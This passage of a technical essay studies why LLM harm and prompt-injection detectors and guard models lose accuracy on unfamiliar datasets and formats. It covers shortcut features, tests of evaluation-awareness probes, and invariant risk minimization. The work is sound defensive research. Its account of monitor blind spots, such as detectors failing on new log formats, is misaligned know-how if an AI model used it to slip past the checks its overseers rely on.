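| Deepset | 37 | 80.2 | 77.7 |
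| Enron emails | 0 | 99.2 | 82.6 |
| Qualifire | 40 | 95.8 | 77.8 |
| Mosscap | 100 | 99.5 | 79.4 |
| Jayavibhav | 50 | 94.5 | 69.1 |

The Enron emails are all harmless, so every error on them is a false alarm. The probe's false positive rate was 0.8% when its training data included Enron emails and 17.4% when it did not. A company that started screening email with this probe could expect a rate closer to 17.4%.

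A detector's average over 17 datasets is a poor predictor of its performance on a new one, even when the content is similar. Under LODO, the Llama probe caught 90.8% of the harmful requests in AdvBench but only 42.8% of those in HarmBench. Results also varied with the monitored model. On InjecAgent, a dataset of attacks hidden in the output of an agent's tools, the probe caught 98.9% of attacks with Llama 3.1 8B and none with Qwen 3.5 2B.

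Single-label datasets explain only part of the drop, because accuracy also fell by an average of 12.5 points on five datasets that contain a reasonable mix of both labels. Recognising that an example comes from a half-malicious dataset does not help predict its label, so the probe must also have used features that separate the two classes inside one dataset but not elsewhere, such as the stock phrases of its attacks. Single-label datasets could still have contributed to the drop on mixed datasets through the training data. For example, a probe that learned from the Enron emails to associate email formatting with the "harmless" label would apply the same association to a mixed dataset.

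### Looking for the shortcuts

Fomin used a sparse autoencoder to find out which features fail to carry over. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a single concept. The autoencoder for Llama has 131,072 features, of which about 47 are active on a typical token. A linear classifier then gives each feature j a coefficient w_j, which is positive if the feature counts towards "malicious" and negative if it counts towards "benign".

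The retention score measures how much of a coefficient survives when a dataset is missing from training. If w_j^(−i) is the coefficient without dataset i, then:

r_j = min over i of ( w_j^(−i) / w_j )

In this invented example, the shop trains a detector on three datasets and then retrains it without each of them.

| Feature | All data | No chats | No emails | No logs | Retention |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
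| Private data goes to an excluded person | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 0.85 |
| Text is a question | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.20 |
| Text contains curly brackets | −1.0 | −0.9 | −1.1 | 0.2 | −0.20 |

The first feature keeps at least 85% of its weight when any one dataset is left out. Most of the second feature's weight comes from the chats. The third feature's weight changes sign without the logs, so curly brackets weakly indicate harm in the other two datasets.

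Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. Among the 50 features with the largest coefficients, 14 (28%) are shortcuts for Llama and 22 (44%) for Gemma. Some of them would be hard to spot by counting how often they are active on malicious and benign prompts. One Llama feature was active much more often on malicious prompts, as a good feature should be, but it kept only 3% of its weight when the Jayavibhav dataset was left out.

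The share of features counted as shortcuts depends heavily on the cutoff. For Llama, it is 14% at a cutoff of 0.3 and 56% at 0.7. The share also rises when more features are included, from 25% of the top 20 to 43% of the top 200 at a cutoff of 0.5. The score itself depends on the collection of datasets, because adding or removing one changes the coefficients used to calculate it. The figure of 28% therefore applies only to one collection and one cutoff.

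A feature can also have low retention without being a shortcut. Mosscap accounts for six of Llama's shortcuts, more than any other dataset. It is the only dataset in the evaluation about extracting a secret password, so a feature that represents password extraction would lose its weight when Mosscap is left out. But every Mosscap prompt also comes with the same system instructions, and a feature that only responds to those instructions would lose its weight too, so the retention score can't be used to distinguish the two.

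Fomin then trained a classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time using the autoencoder's features and 89.1% using the raw activations, compared with 5.6% for random guessing among the 18 datasets. The information needed for the shortcut is therefore easy to extract from the activations. The 16 directions that best identify the dataset make up 0.4% of the dimensions of Llama's activations but account for 9.2% of the norm of the safety classifier's weights. This partial overlap is some evidence that the safety classifier uses the information, but not proof.

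Removing the 14 Llama shortcuts barely changed the average AUC on mixed datasets under LODO, which went from 0.867 to 0.866, so Fomin does not claim that these shortcuts cause the gap. Other features apparently carry much the same information. Shortcuts could still contribute to the gap, since the experiment removed only 14 of 131,072 features. Fomin also tried standard domain generalization methods, but they did not close the gap.

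### New prompts for published guards

LODO requires retraining the detector, which outsiders cannot do for a published guard whose training data is secret. They can instead test the guard on prompts written too recently to be in that data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared guards on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 newly written ones.

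All nine guards in the comparison were less accurate on the new prompts than on the public set, by between 6.5 and 57.2 points. However, a much larger share of the new prompts are harmful. The new set has 135 harmful prompts and 10 harmless ones, while the public set has about 800 harmful and 500 harmless. A guard that labels almost every prompt harmless will therefore do worse on the new set even if novelty doesn't affect it.

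Young also gives each guard's overall accuracy on harmful prompts, so we can calculate a range for the gap on harmful prompts alone. For example, Llama Guard 3 8B was right on 36 of the new prompts. At most 10 of those were harmless, so it caught between 26 and 36 of the 135 harmful ones, or 19 to 27%. Subtracting these from the total number of harmful prompts it caught shows that it caught 21 to 22% of the public ones. The last column of the table gives the results for every guard.

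| Guard | Accuracy, public (%) | Accuracy, new (%) | Drop (points) | Drop on harmful prompts only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0 | 33.8 | 57.2 | 53 to 62 |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1 | 41.5 | 45.6 | 39 to 48 |
| Nemotron Safety 8B | 64.8 | 24.1 | 40.6 | 22 to 31 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 66.2 | 27.6 | 38.6 | 18 to 27 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8 | 46.9 | 37.9 | 31 to 40 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5 | 29.7 | 27.8 | 0 to 9 |
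| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1 | 24.8 | 26.2 | −6 to 3 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9 | 51.0 | 9.9 | 3 to 12 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2 | 49.7 | 6.5 | −4 to 5 |

The drops for Qwen3Guard, WildGuard and the newer Granite Guardian are real. Llama Guard 3 8B may show no drop at all, because it misses about four in five harmful prompts in both sets. Young recommends choosing guards by how well they generalize, and names the older Granite Guardian and the small Llama Guard as possible choices. That advice seems doubtful given these numbers. A guard that catches half of the familiar attacks has less room for its detection rate to fall, and neither guard clearly beats the newer Granite Guardian on the new prompts, given a margin of error of about 8 points.

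It is unclear why the better guards perform so much worse on the new prompts. Their training data may have included the public prompts, or they may have learned the style of such prompts. The new prompts may also be harder, since Young wrote them to test particular kinds of attack. Young accepts that the experiment cannot determine the cause.

### What leaving out a dataset cannot separate

When Fomin leaves the Enron emails out of training, the probe loses its examples of email formatting and most of its examples of office gossip, meeting schedules and energy trading, all written by the staff of one company. Datasets differ in topic, source, format and labelling policy, and a leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) score reflects all of these differences.

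| Test data | Accuracy, detector A | Accuracy, detector B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Familiar topic, familiar format | 95 | 95 |
| Familiar topic, new format | 93 | 72 |
| New topic, familiar format | 72 | 93 |
| New topic, new format | 70 | 70 |

A random split measures the first row and LODO measures something like the last, so both detectors show a gap of 25 points. But A struggles with unfamiliar topics and needs examples of more kinds of harm, while B struggles with unfamiliar formats. The middle two rows would reveal this difference, but a collection of existing datasets rarely contains the data for them.

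A LODO score also depends on which datasets remain in the collection. Fomin repeated the test leaving out whole categories of data. When AdvBench and HarmBench were left out together, accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%, so training on either one had improved accuracy on the other. LODO therefore overestimates accuracy on a truly new source if the collection contains datasets similar to the one left out.

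Isolating the effect of format requires versions of the same case that differ only in format, as when Demirkiran and Ernstberger rewrote only the user's instruction. Format should also not predict the label across the versions. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, applied this to a related kind of probe, meant to detect whether a language model is being tested or used normally. Such probes are usually trained on benchmark questions as examples of testing and ordinary chats as examples of normal use. Devbunova added the two missing combinations by rewriting ordinary requests as benchmark questions and using conversational text from a test of dialogue skills. The table shows the percentage of each group that the probe labelled "test".

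| Prompts | Correct label | Usual training | Trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Benchmark questions | test | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Conversational test items | test | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Ordinary chats | normal use | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary requests in benchmark format | normal use | 94.5 | 7.2 |

With the usual training, the detector's verdict depends on the format in all four groups. Rewriting ordinary requests in a formal academic tone, without the benchmark layout, barely changed the verdict, so the effect comes from the layout.

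The last column does not show that the retrained probe learned something general. Devbunova tested it on a random fifth of the same four groups, and all the conversational test items come from one dataset, so a probe that recognised that dataset would also score 100%. A better test would use a format that was absent from training.

### A test with held-out formats

Nobody in the studies above ran such a test for harm detection, but their results suggest what it should contain.

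The shop might start from cases instead of texts, writing down several hundred situations as plain facts, such as who asks for what, who objects and what the agent does. Each harmful case would have a harmless version that differs in one fact, like the "may_share" field in Dana's record. The shop would then write every case in every format, including a prompt, a conversation, an email thread, a JSON log and a shell log.

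The shop has to split the data twice. It first divides the cases, keeping twins together, so that no version of a test case appears in training. Otherwise the detector could recognise Dana's name. The shop then leaves one format out of training and tests the detector on the new cases in both the trained formats and the omitted one. Since the cases are the same, any difference in accuracy comes from the format. The shop repeats this for each format, as LODO does for each dataset.

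A detector's performance on a format missing from its training data depends on how different that format is from the ones it was trained on. A detector trained on JSON logs may handle shell logs, while one trained without any logs may fail on them. Pham and colleagues distinguish a new schema from a new family of inputs, and tests should report results for each separately.

Detectors need both malicious and harmless examples of every format, in training and in testing. Akhi added 24 malicious examples of the withheld types to the detector's training data, then tested it on new prompts in one of the unusual forms. The share of malicious prompts it caught rose from 23.3% to 96.0%. But the detector had seen no harmless examples in such forms, and the share of harmless prompts it correctly passed fell from 92.0% to 9.3%, which a test with only malicious prompts would not have shown.

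Rewriting requests can add clues that affect the detector. In Devbunova's first attempt, the model that rewrote the requests sometimes also filled in an answer, and the probe labelled only 55 to 70% of those multiple-choice versions "test". With the answers removed, it labelled 94 to 95% "test". Harmful and harmless cases should therefore go through the same rewriting process, and people should check a sample of the results.

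A simple classifier that uses only word counts is a useful check on the finished data. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, found that such a classifier could separate a standard set of harmful and harmless instructions with an AUC of 0.993. If it does that well on the new test, the test does not require understanding the case. A classifier that receives only the name of the format should have an AUC of 0.5, the level of chance.

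A test needs more than one example of each format, because logs and the instructions around a prompt can be written in many ways. Young ran the same 1,445 prompts through seven instruction templates. Accuracy varied by 1.0 point for Qwen3Guard 8B and by 20.7 points for ShieldGemma 2B, which scored between 48.6% and 69.3%.

Noël worked out how many wordings a fair comparison needs, using the same kind of probe as Devbunova. Noël put identical task texts into 36 combinations of surrounding wording and measured how well the resulting probes worked on four sizes of one language model. Depending on the wording alone, the correlation between a probe's score and the size of the model ranged from −0.99 to +0.94. The reliability of such a comparison, on a scale from 0 to 1, is:

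reliability = V_model / (V_model + V_wording/k + V_items/n + V_rest/(kn))

V_model is the variance due to real differences between the models. V_wording is the variance from different wordings favouring different models, and V_items is the variance from different test items favouring different models. V_rest is the remaining variance, k is the number of wordings and n is the number of sets of items. Adding items reduces the V_items and V_rest terms but does not change V_wording/k.

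In Noël's data, V_wording was 13 times V_items. Reliability was 0.018 with one wording and one set of items. Unlimited items would raise it to only 0.021, while unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541. Under the more generous assumption that the models really differ as much as published scores suggest, about nine wordings would give a reliability of 0.80, the conventional standard. These estimates are based on four models and do not concern harm, so nine is a rough guide. Still, a test comparing detectors should probably use ten versions of a log format before adding another thousand cases.

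The shop should choose the threshold on the familiar formats and keep it fixed, because it would have no labelled data to adjust it when a new format arrives. Reporting the true and false positive rates at that threshold along with AUC shows whether the new format has shifted the scores or changed their order. The shop should also compare the flip rate with the rate for a placebo change, and count all versions of a case as one observation when calculating the margin of error. With a flip rate of 5%, about 450 independent cases give a margin of 2 points either way, but ten versions each of 45 cases could give a much wider one.

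Cases written for a test will be tidier than real logs, which contain failed calls, irrelevant output and half-finished tasks. The shop would still need to run LODO on real data to see how the detector performs on those. If the detector did well on the matched cases but poorly under LODO, the format would be a less likely cause of the errors than the topics, the labelling policy or the untidiness of real logs.

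## Invariant risk minimization step by step

Fomin's retention score finds unstable features after training by removing a dataset and checking which weights collapse. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) uses the same kind of instability during training to keep a detector from relying on such features. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) starts from the observation that shuffling data from several sources together destroys the information about which correlations hold in all of them.

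### One classifier for every source

IRM divides a detector into two parts. A representation Φ converts the input into features, and a classifier w converts the features into a score. The goal is to find features for which a single classifier is the best possible one in every training environment:

minimize over Φ and w: Σ_e R_e(w ∘ Φ)

subject to: for every e, no classifier v makes R_e(v ∘ Φ) smaller than R_e(w ∘ Φ)

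Here e runs over the training environments, R_e is the average loss on environment e, and w ∘ Φ means applying Φ first and then w. The problem has two levels because checking the condition for a candidate Φ requires solving another minimization in each environment.

With the usual loss functions, the condition means that among inputs to which Φ gives the same features, the share that is harmful must be the same in every environment.

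In the two-cue example, the format cue points to the correct label in 90% of cases in source A and 80% in source B, while the content cue is right 75% of the time in both. If Φ keeps only the format cue, the best weight on it is ln 9 = 2.20 in A and ln 4 = 1.39 in B, so no single classifier is best in both. With only the content cue, the best weight is ln 3 = 1.10 in both, so the condition holds. Keeping both cues also fails, because when both point to harm, the case is harmful 96.4% of the time in A and 92.3% in B. Keeping neither cue meets the condition, since half the cases in each source are harmful, but the loss is higher than with the content cue alone, so IRM selects the content cue.

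Reweighting the sources in ordinary training would not achieve this. The format cue is right between 80% and 90% of the time in any mixture of A and B, so it is always more accurate than the content cue. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that minimizing the error in the worst training environment, a common alternative, amounts to such a reweighting under standard regularity conditions.

### From the condition to a penalty

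The two-level problem is too hard to solve directly when the model is a neural network, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a version called IRMv1, which they derive in three steps.

First, they turn the strict condition into a penalty, which measures how far w is from the best classifier in each environment.

Second, Invariant Risk Minimization uses the slope of the loss at w as its training measure. The slope is zero when w is the best classifier, and it changes smoothly as the representation changes. The distance between w and the best classifier is harder to train with because it can jump. As a representation shrinks a spurious feature towards zero, the best classifier compensates by putting an ever larger weight on it, so the distance jumps at the point where the feature disappears.

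Third, they fix w at 1. Halving every feature and doubling every weight leaves a detector's scores unchanged, so training could otherwise shrink the penalty without changing any prediction. With w fixed, Φ outputs the score itself, and the problem becomes:

minimize over Φ: Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ · (slope_e)² ]

slope_e = the derivative of R_e(w · Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1

The number λ, which is zero or larger, sets the strength of the penalty. At λ = 0, IRMv1 is ordinary training (ERM).

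The slope shows what would happen if we multiplied all the detector's scores in one environment by a number slightly above 1. If the loss would fall, the slope is negative and the detector is underconfident there. If the loss would rise, it is overconfident. For a detector that uses a single cue with weight b, where the cue is right with frequency p_e in environment e, the slope under the usual logistic loss is:

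slope_e = b · (σ(b) − p_e)

The sigmoid σ(b) is the detector's confidence and p_e is its accuracy, so the penalty depends on the gap between confidence and accuracy. Expected calibration error depends on the same gap, but IRMv1 measures it separately in each environment.

### The penalty for the two cues

The table shows this formula's values for a detector that uses only the format cue, with the pooled weight of 1.73, and for one that uses only the content cue.

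| Detector | Source | Accuracy | Confidence | Loss | Slope |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Format cue, weight 1.73 | A | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.336 | −0.087 |
| Format cue, weight 1.73 | B | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.509 | +0.087 |
| Content cue, weight 1.10 | A | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.562 | 0 |
| Content cue, weight 1.10 | B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.562 | 0 |

The format detector has a lower total loss than the content detector, 0.845 against 1.125. Its squared slopes add up to 0.0150, while the content detector's are zero. The content detector therefore has the lower IRMv1 objective once λ exceeds 0.279 / 0.0150, or about 19.

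Ordinary training would produce a detector that combines both cues at these weights. That detector has a total loss of 0.709 and slopes of −0.058 and +0.058, so the pure content detector beats it only when λ exceeds about 62.

IRMv1 can also produce weights in between. At λ = 100, the best weights are about 1.4 on content and 0.8 on format. The content cue determines every verdict, so accuracy stays at 75% when the format cue becomes misleading in use. Format still affects the detector's confidence. No finite λ removes the format cue completely, because adding a small format weight to the content detector lowers the loss in proportion to that weight but raises the penalty only in proportion to its square.

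The percentages in the example come from Colored MNIST, an image test that Arjovsky and colleagues designed for IRM. The task is to tell whether a handwritten digit is in the range 0–4 or 5–9. The digit's shape corresponds to the content cue and its colour to the format cue. As in the example, the colour is right only 10% of the time in the test environment.

| Training method | Accuracy, training environments | Accuracy, test environment |
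|---|---:|---:|
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRMv1 | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| ERM on images without colour | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Best possible without colour | 75 | 75 |

IRMv1 came close to the model that never had access to colour, but it was helped by the choice of settings. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, note that the original experiment selected the IRMv1 network partly by its accuracy in the test environment, which a developer preparing for an unknown format cannot do. When they drew the penalty weight λ at random between 100 and 1 million, as in the original search, IRMv1 still clearly beat ERM on this task. But when they selected a network by its training objective alone, its test loss was notably worse than that of a model with no information at all. They know of no principled way to choose λ.

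### What can serve as an environment in harm detection

For a harm detector, the environments could be datasets, customers, agent frameworks or time periods, but the link between format and label has to differ among them. If the format cue were right 85% of the time in both of the shop's sources, the format detector's confidence would match its accuracy in both. Both slopes would then be zero, and IRMv1 would keep the format cue at any λ.

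Nearly equal rates are almost as bad. With rates of 86% and 84%, the slopes shrink to a fifth of their earlier size and their squares to a twenty-fifth, so the λ at which content beats format rises from about 19 to about 464. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) proves a general form of this result. When training environments are very similar, a detector based on spurious features can have a small penalty in all of them and a large one in the test environment. Its proposed fix is to extrapolate beyond the training distributions. Splitting one dataset at random doesn't produce useful environments, because both halves follow the same distribution. *Feature Matching Intervention* (2025) notes that with a single environment, the condition has no effect and IRM reduces to ordinary training.

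IRMv1 can fail completely if each format is its own environment, which is the obvious choice for this problem. Suppose all chats form one environment, 90% of them harmful, and all tool logs form another, 10% of them harmful. A detector that uses only the format could give every chat a score of +ln 9 and every log a score of −ln 9. It would be 90% confident and 90% accurate in both environments, so its penalty would be zero. Its loss would also be lower than the content detector's, so IRMv1 would select it.

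*Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) points out that IRM compares environments only where their features overlap, so it has nothing to compare if the representation reveals which environment an input came from. This can easily happen when harm datasets are pooled, because many of them contain only one label and, as Fomin showed, are easy to recognise. A classifier that recognised the dataset and output the proportion of its prompts that are malicious would have a penalty of almost zero.

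Guo and colleagues tested IRM on a version of Colored MNIST with three colours. The first class made up 90% of the images in one training environment and 10% in the other. The strength ρ controls how closely colour follows the label and the environment. To repair IRM, they added a second penalty that pushes the features of each class to have the same distribution in every environment. The table shows accuracy in a new environment.

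| Method | ρ = 0.80 | ρ = 0.85 | ρ = 0.90 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ERM | 30.2 | 27.8 | 24.6 |
| IRM | 58.0 | 50.6 | 49.3 |
| Matching penalty alone | 30.4 | 29.5 | 25.5 |
| IRM with matching penalty | 70.2 | 63.9 | 49.3 |
| Model without colour | 73.1 | 73.5 | 73.6 |

The repair helped at the two lower strengths but had no effect at the highest. Balancing the classes by repeating examples of the rarer class in each environment did not help, because colour still predicted the class there.

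Matching features could also make harm detection worse. If the harmful chats are mostly about weapons and the harmful logs are mostly privacy leaks, their content differs, and forcing their features to match would remove information that the detector needs. Arjovsky and colleagues make the same objection to matching methods in general.

A better arrangement puts every format and both labels into each environment, keeps the share of harmful cases equal and varies only how strongly format is linked to label. Source A's 1,000 cases would be 450 harmful chats, 50 harmless chats, 50 harmful logs and 450 harmless logs. Source B would have 400, 100, 100 and 400, in the same order. But anyone with that many harmful logs and harmless chats could just as well use equal numbers of all four kinds, and ordinary training would then not reward the classifier for using the format cue. IRM is more attractive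 for shortcuts that nobody has identified, though developers can only hope that these vary among their sources.

The labelling policy, however, must be the same in every source. If source B's annotators counted an address as private and source A's did not, the link between content and label would differ between the sources, and IRMv1 would penalize the content cue just as it penalizes the format cue.

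### How many environments IRM needs

Arjovsky and colleagues prove a guarantee for linear models whose representation keeps r of the data's d dimensions. A classifier that is best in every training environment is also best in all the others if there are more than d − r + d/r training environments and these differ enough from one another. With d = 100 and r = 10, the guarantee requires more than 100 training environments. Arjovsky and colleagues call this result pessimistic because two environments were often enough in their experiments.

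In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) found a sharper limit for a specific model of the data. Each case has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with fixed probability. It also has two groups of features:

invariant features: normally distributed around y · μ_c, with variance σ_c²

environmental features: normally distributed around y · μ_e, with variance σ_e²

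The mean μ_c and variance σ_c² are the same everywhere, while μ_e and σ_e² differ between environments. The detector receives a mixture of the two groups and could in principle recover both from it. Rosenfeld and colleagues also assume unlimited data from each environment, so their results reflect the objective rather than a shortage of examples.

If the mixture is linear, IRM finds the best invariant detector exactly when there are more environments than environmental features (setting aside special coincidences). Otherwise, some detector that uses environmental features meets the IRM condition and has a lower loss than the best invariant detector.

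To see why, suppose the shop's sources differ in two format features, which each have variance 1 and are independent of each other once the label is known. The table gives each feature's average among harmful cases. Harmless cases have the same average with the opposite sign.

| Source | Question marks | Ordinary sentences | Sum of the two |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 3 |
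| C | 2 | 2 | 4 |

With only A and B, each feature alone is unstable. For example, the best weight on question marks is 4 in A and 2 in B. But the best weight on the sum of the features is 3 in both sources, so a detector that uses the sum meets the IRM condition even though it ignores content. Adding source C rules out this detector, because the best weight on the sum is 4 there, and no other combination works in all three sources. In general, each new environment adds one equation that a combination of spurious features must satisfy, and the equations rule out every combination only when they outnumber the features.

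If there are too few environments and the environmental features are informative enough, a detector can do better on the training data by using only those features than by using only invariant ones. This is a serious obstacle for harm detection. Under this model, using Fomin's 17 evaluation datasets as environments could rule out at most 16 spurious features. He found 14 shortcuts among the 50 largest coefficients of the Llama probe alone, so the total is probably higher, although his features need not correspond to the dimensions in the theorem.

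The result for non-linear models is worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a detector that uses only the invariant features near the training environments and behaves like the ERM detector everywhere else. With 100 environmental features, one version matches the best invariant detector on all but about four in a million training inputs. Its penalty is tiny, and training with IRMv1 would often select it. In an environment far enough from all the training ones, it behaves like the ERM detector on almost every input, and if the spurious correlations also reverse strongly enough, it misclassifies nearly every input. In the shop's case, such a detector would classify chats and emails by their content but rely on shortcuts when it receives its first tool log.

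This theorem shows what the objective permits, which may differ from what training finds. The detector in the proof changes its behaviour abruptly at the edge of the training data, and ordinary training may be unlikely to produce one like it. But Arjovsky and colleagues tried to extend their own guarantee to non-linear models and could not, so they have no result that counters the theorem. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend all their theorems to several proposed alternatives to IRM, such as penalizing differences in loss between environments.

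### Where IRMv1 departs from IRM

Kamath and colleagues studied this two-cue problem and found a failure that adding environments cannot fix. Under the full IRM condition, the share of harmful cases at each score level, such as 0.9, must be the same in every environment. IRMv1 checks only one number per environment, the slope, so overconfidence at one score level can cancel underconfidence at another.

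They use the squared error, ½(f − y)², which allows a short derivation. Let the two cues x₁ (content) and x₂ (format) each be +1 for harm and −1 for no harm, and let the detector be f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Write a for the content cue's correlation with the label, which is twice its accuracy minus 1, and b_e for the format cue's correlation in environment e. The slope is then:

slope_e = w₁² + w₂² + 2·w₁·w₂·a·b_e − w₁·a − w₂·b_e

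If w₁ = 1/(2a), the two terms with b_e cancel. The remaining terms cancel if w₁² + w₂² = ½. A detector with these weights uses the format cue, yet its slope is zero in every environment, however much the format correlation varies. Such weights exist only if a is above 0.707, which means that the content cue is right more than 85.4% of the time. For logistic loss, Kamath and colleagues put the limit at about 92.3%.

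In the main example, the content cue is right 90% of the time. The format cue is right 80% and 75% of the time in the two training sets, but only 10% of the time in the test set. The table gives the loss of each method's best detector.

| Method | Training, format right 80% | Training, format right 75% | Test, format right 10% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM, full condition | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
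| IRMv1, very large λ | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| No information (always 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Here IRMv1 does worse than ordinary training in the new environment, and raising λ makes it rely more on the format cue. The earlier two-cue example avoids this problem only because its content cue is right just 75% of the time. A good detector's accuracy could easily exceed the limit. When Wang and colleagues questioned language models directly, the models recognised at least 96.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench.

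In this example, IRMv1 harms only the detector's confidence, because the content cue keeps the larger weight and decides every verdict. That would still matter to a router. In the logistic version, with a content cue that is right 95% of the time, the IRMv1 detector is only 71% confident when the cues disagree. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on a matching image task, IRMv1 did about as badly as ERM. Its predicted disadvantage relative to ERM became clearer when they gave the network shape and colour as separate inputs.

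Even the full IRM condition can select the wrong detector when more than one meets it. Kamath and colleagues describe two cues that are equally reliable when present, but each is sometimes absent. The first is absent in a third of cases in every environment, while the second is absent at a rate that varies between environments. If the second is absent less often than the first in the training environments, IRM selects a detector that relies on the second. If that cue is then nearly always absent in a new environment, the detector gets almost no signal. An explicit sentence such as "she asked us not to share it" could be a cue of this kind, reliable wherever it occurs but missing from most tool logs.

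Another problem is that no useful detector meets the condition exactly in a finite sample, where the content cue might be right 75.5% of the time in one source and 74.5% in the other. When Kamath and colleagues changed the correlations in an example by about half a percentage point, only an uninformative detector met the strict form of the linear condition. For moderate values of λ, IRMv1 gave similar results with and without these changes, but as λ grew it abruptly collapsed to the same useless detector. A developer therefore has to choose a λ large enough to suppress the shortcut but small enough for the amount of data.

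### Repairs and replies

One repair to invariant risk minimization also limits how much information the representation carries. In *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) study tasks in which the invariant features contain all the information about the label. Harm detection is close to this if the annotators apply a clear policy to complete cases. A detector can then add a format cue to its score without making an error in any training source, but a more extreme value of that cue in a new format could still change the verdict. Ahuja and colleagues prove that invariance alone is not enough for such tasks, and that adding the information limit fixes key failures. Their guarantee still requires strong restrictions on how the new environment may differ from the training ones.

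*What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) also gives a reason to prefer smaller representations. It shows that, under certain conditions on the environments, many sets of features are invariant, but there is only one smallest set, and it consists of the direct causes of the label. For a harm label, those would be the facts of the case and the policy.

Other repairs change the training procedure. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* replaces the two-level problem with a game in which each environment has its own classifier and the detector combines them. Training stops when changing any one classifier alone would not improve the result for its environment. The reported accuracy was similar to or better than the original method's and varied much less between runs. This makes IRM easier to train but does not supply missing environments.

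*Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) describes ZIN, a method for data without environment labels. ZIN learns to divide the data into environments using additional information about each example, which for the shop might be the date or the customer. Inferring environments without such information seems less promising. In the test by Guo and colleagues, a method that discarded the known environments and inferred its own reached 43.4% at ρ = 0.80, compared with 58.0% for IRM.

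*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence for IRM on text. They trained a linear classifier on the fixed features of a small language model, using book reviews, news articles and film descriptions. They added a shortcut to each dataset in three ways, in which the label caused the shortcut, a hidden common cause linked the two, or the selection of examples linked them. For instance, they inserted a marker word that agreed with the label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. When the shortcut was reversed in the test data, IRMv1 beat ERM in all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut type, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. On data like the training data, it scored 2.2 to 11.7 points below ERM.

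These gains do not contradict the theory. Each experiment had two environments and one deliberate shortcut, which satisfies the limit that Rosenfeld and colleagues derived. In the marker-word experiments, Grunenwald and colleagues also mislabeled 20% of the examples, so no content cue could be right more than about 80% of the time. That is below the level at which IRMv1 failed for Kamath and colleagues. Shortcuts that carry some meaning, such as actors' names, needed a carefully chosen penalty. Alarming words in a harm detector are probably more like actors' names than inserted markers.

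Earlier results on text were mixed, and the choice of environments seems to explain much of the difference. Grunenwald and colleagues cite 2021 work by Dranker and colleagues, who tested IRM on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. IRM helped little when the environments were natural genres of text, and helped more when the researchers built environments that differed in how common a known bias was. Existing formats such as chats, emails and logs are more like genres than these constructed environments, so a team that used them as environments should probably expect the weaker result.

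Lopez-Paz, one of IRM's inventors, still defends the principle. In *Against All Likelihood* (2026), he argues that a statement's truth depends on what stays the same across environments, not on how probable the statement is under one distribution. He describes learning from data as underspecified, because many rules can perform well but only one generalizes to new environments as intended. Arjovsky and colleagues also argue in the original IRM paper that ordinary training (ERM) on data from many environments can reach the invariant solution without any penalty, if annotators everywhere label the same text in the same way and the model is able to make no errors.

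## Invariance methods tested on harm detection

Few published studies have tested invariance methods on harm detection. Most concern toxic comments on news sites or, more recently, attacks on language models. IRM and related methods brought clear gains when researchers had built the shortcut into the data or knew which groups it affected. They did little for detectors applied to a new dataset.

### Toxic comments with a reversed shortcut

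*Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning* (Adragna, Madras and colleagues, 2020) reported an early direct test on Civil Comments, a set of reader comments that people have labelled for toxicity and for the demographic groups mentioned. About 28% of the comments tagged "black" are toxic, compared with 11% of all comments, so an ordinary detector can learn to treat any mention of the group as a sign of toxicity.

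The researchers strengthened this link in the training environments and reversed it in the test environment. In every environment, half the comments were toxic and half mentioned the group. Whether a comment mentioned the group correctly predicted its label for 80% of comments in one training environment, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test environment. These percentages come from Colored MNIST, which uses colour instead of the mention of a group.

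The researchers used a fixed language model to turn each comment into a vector, then trained a linear classifier on the vectors, once with ERM and once with IRMv1. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Group mentioned | ERM, training conditions | IRM, training conditions | ERM, reversed | IRM, reversed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Black | 85.3 | 80.6 | 48.2 | 58.1 |
| Muslim | 84.7 | 81.1 | 48.6 | 57.0 |
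| LGBTQ | 84.4 | 78.7 | 55.7 | 60.5 |
| Neurodiverse | 83.0 | 80.3 | 63.0 | 62.5 |

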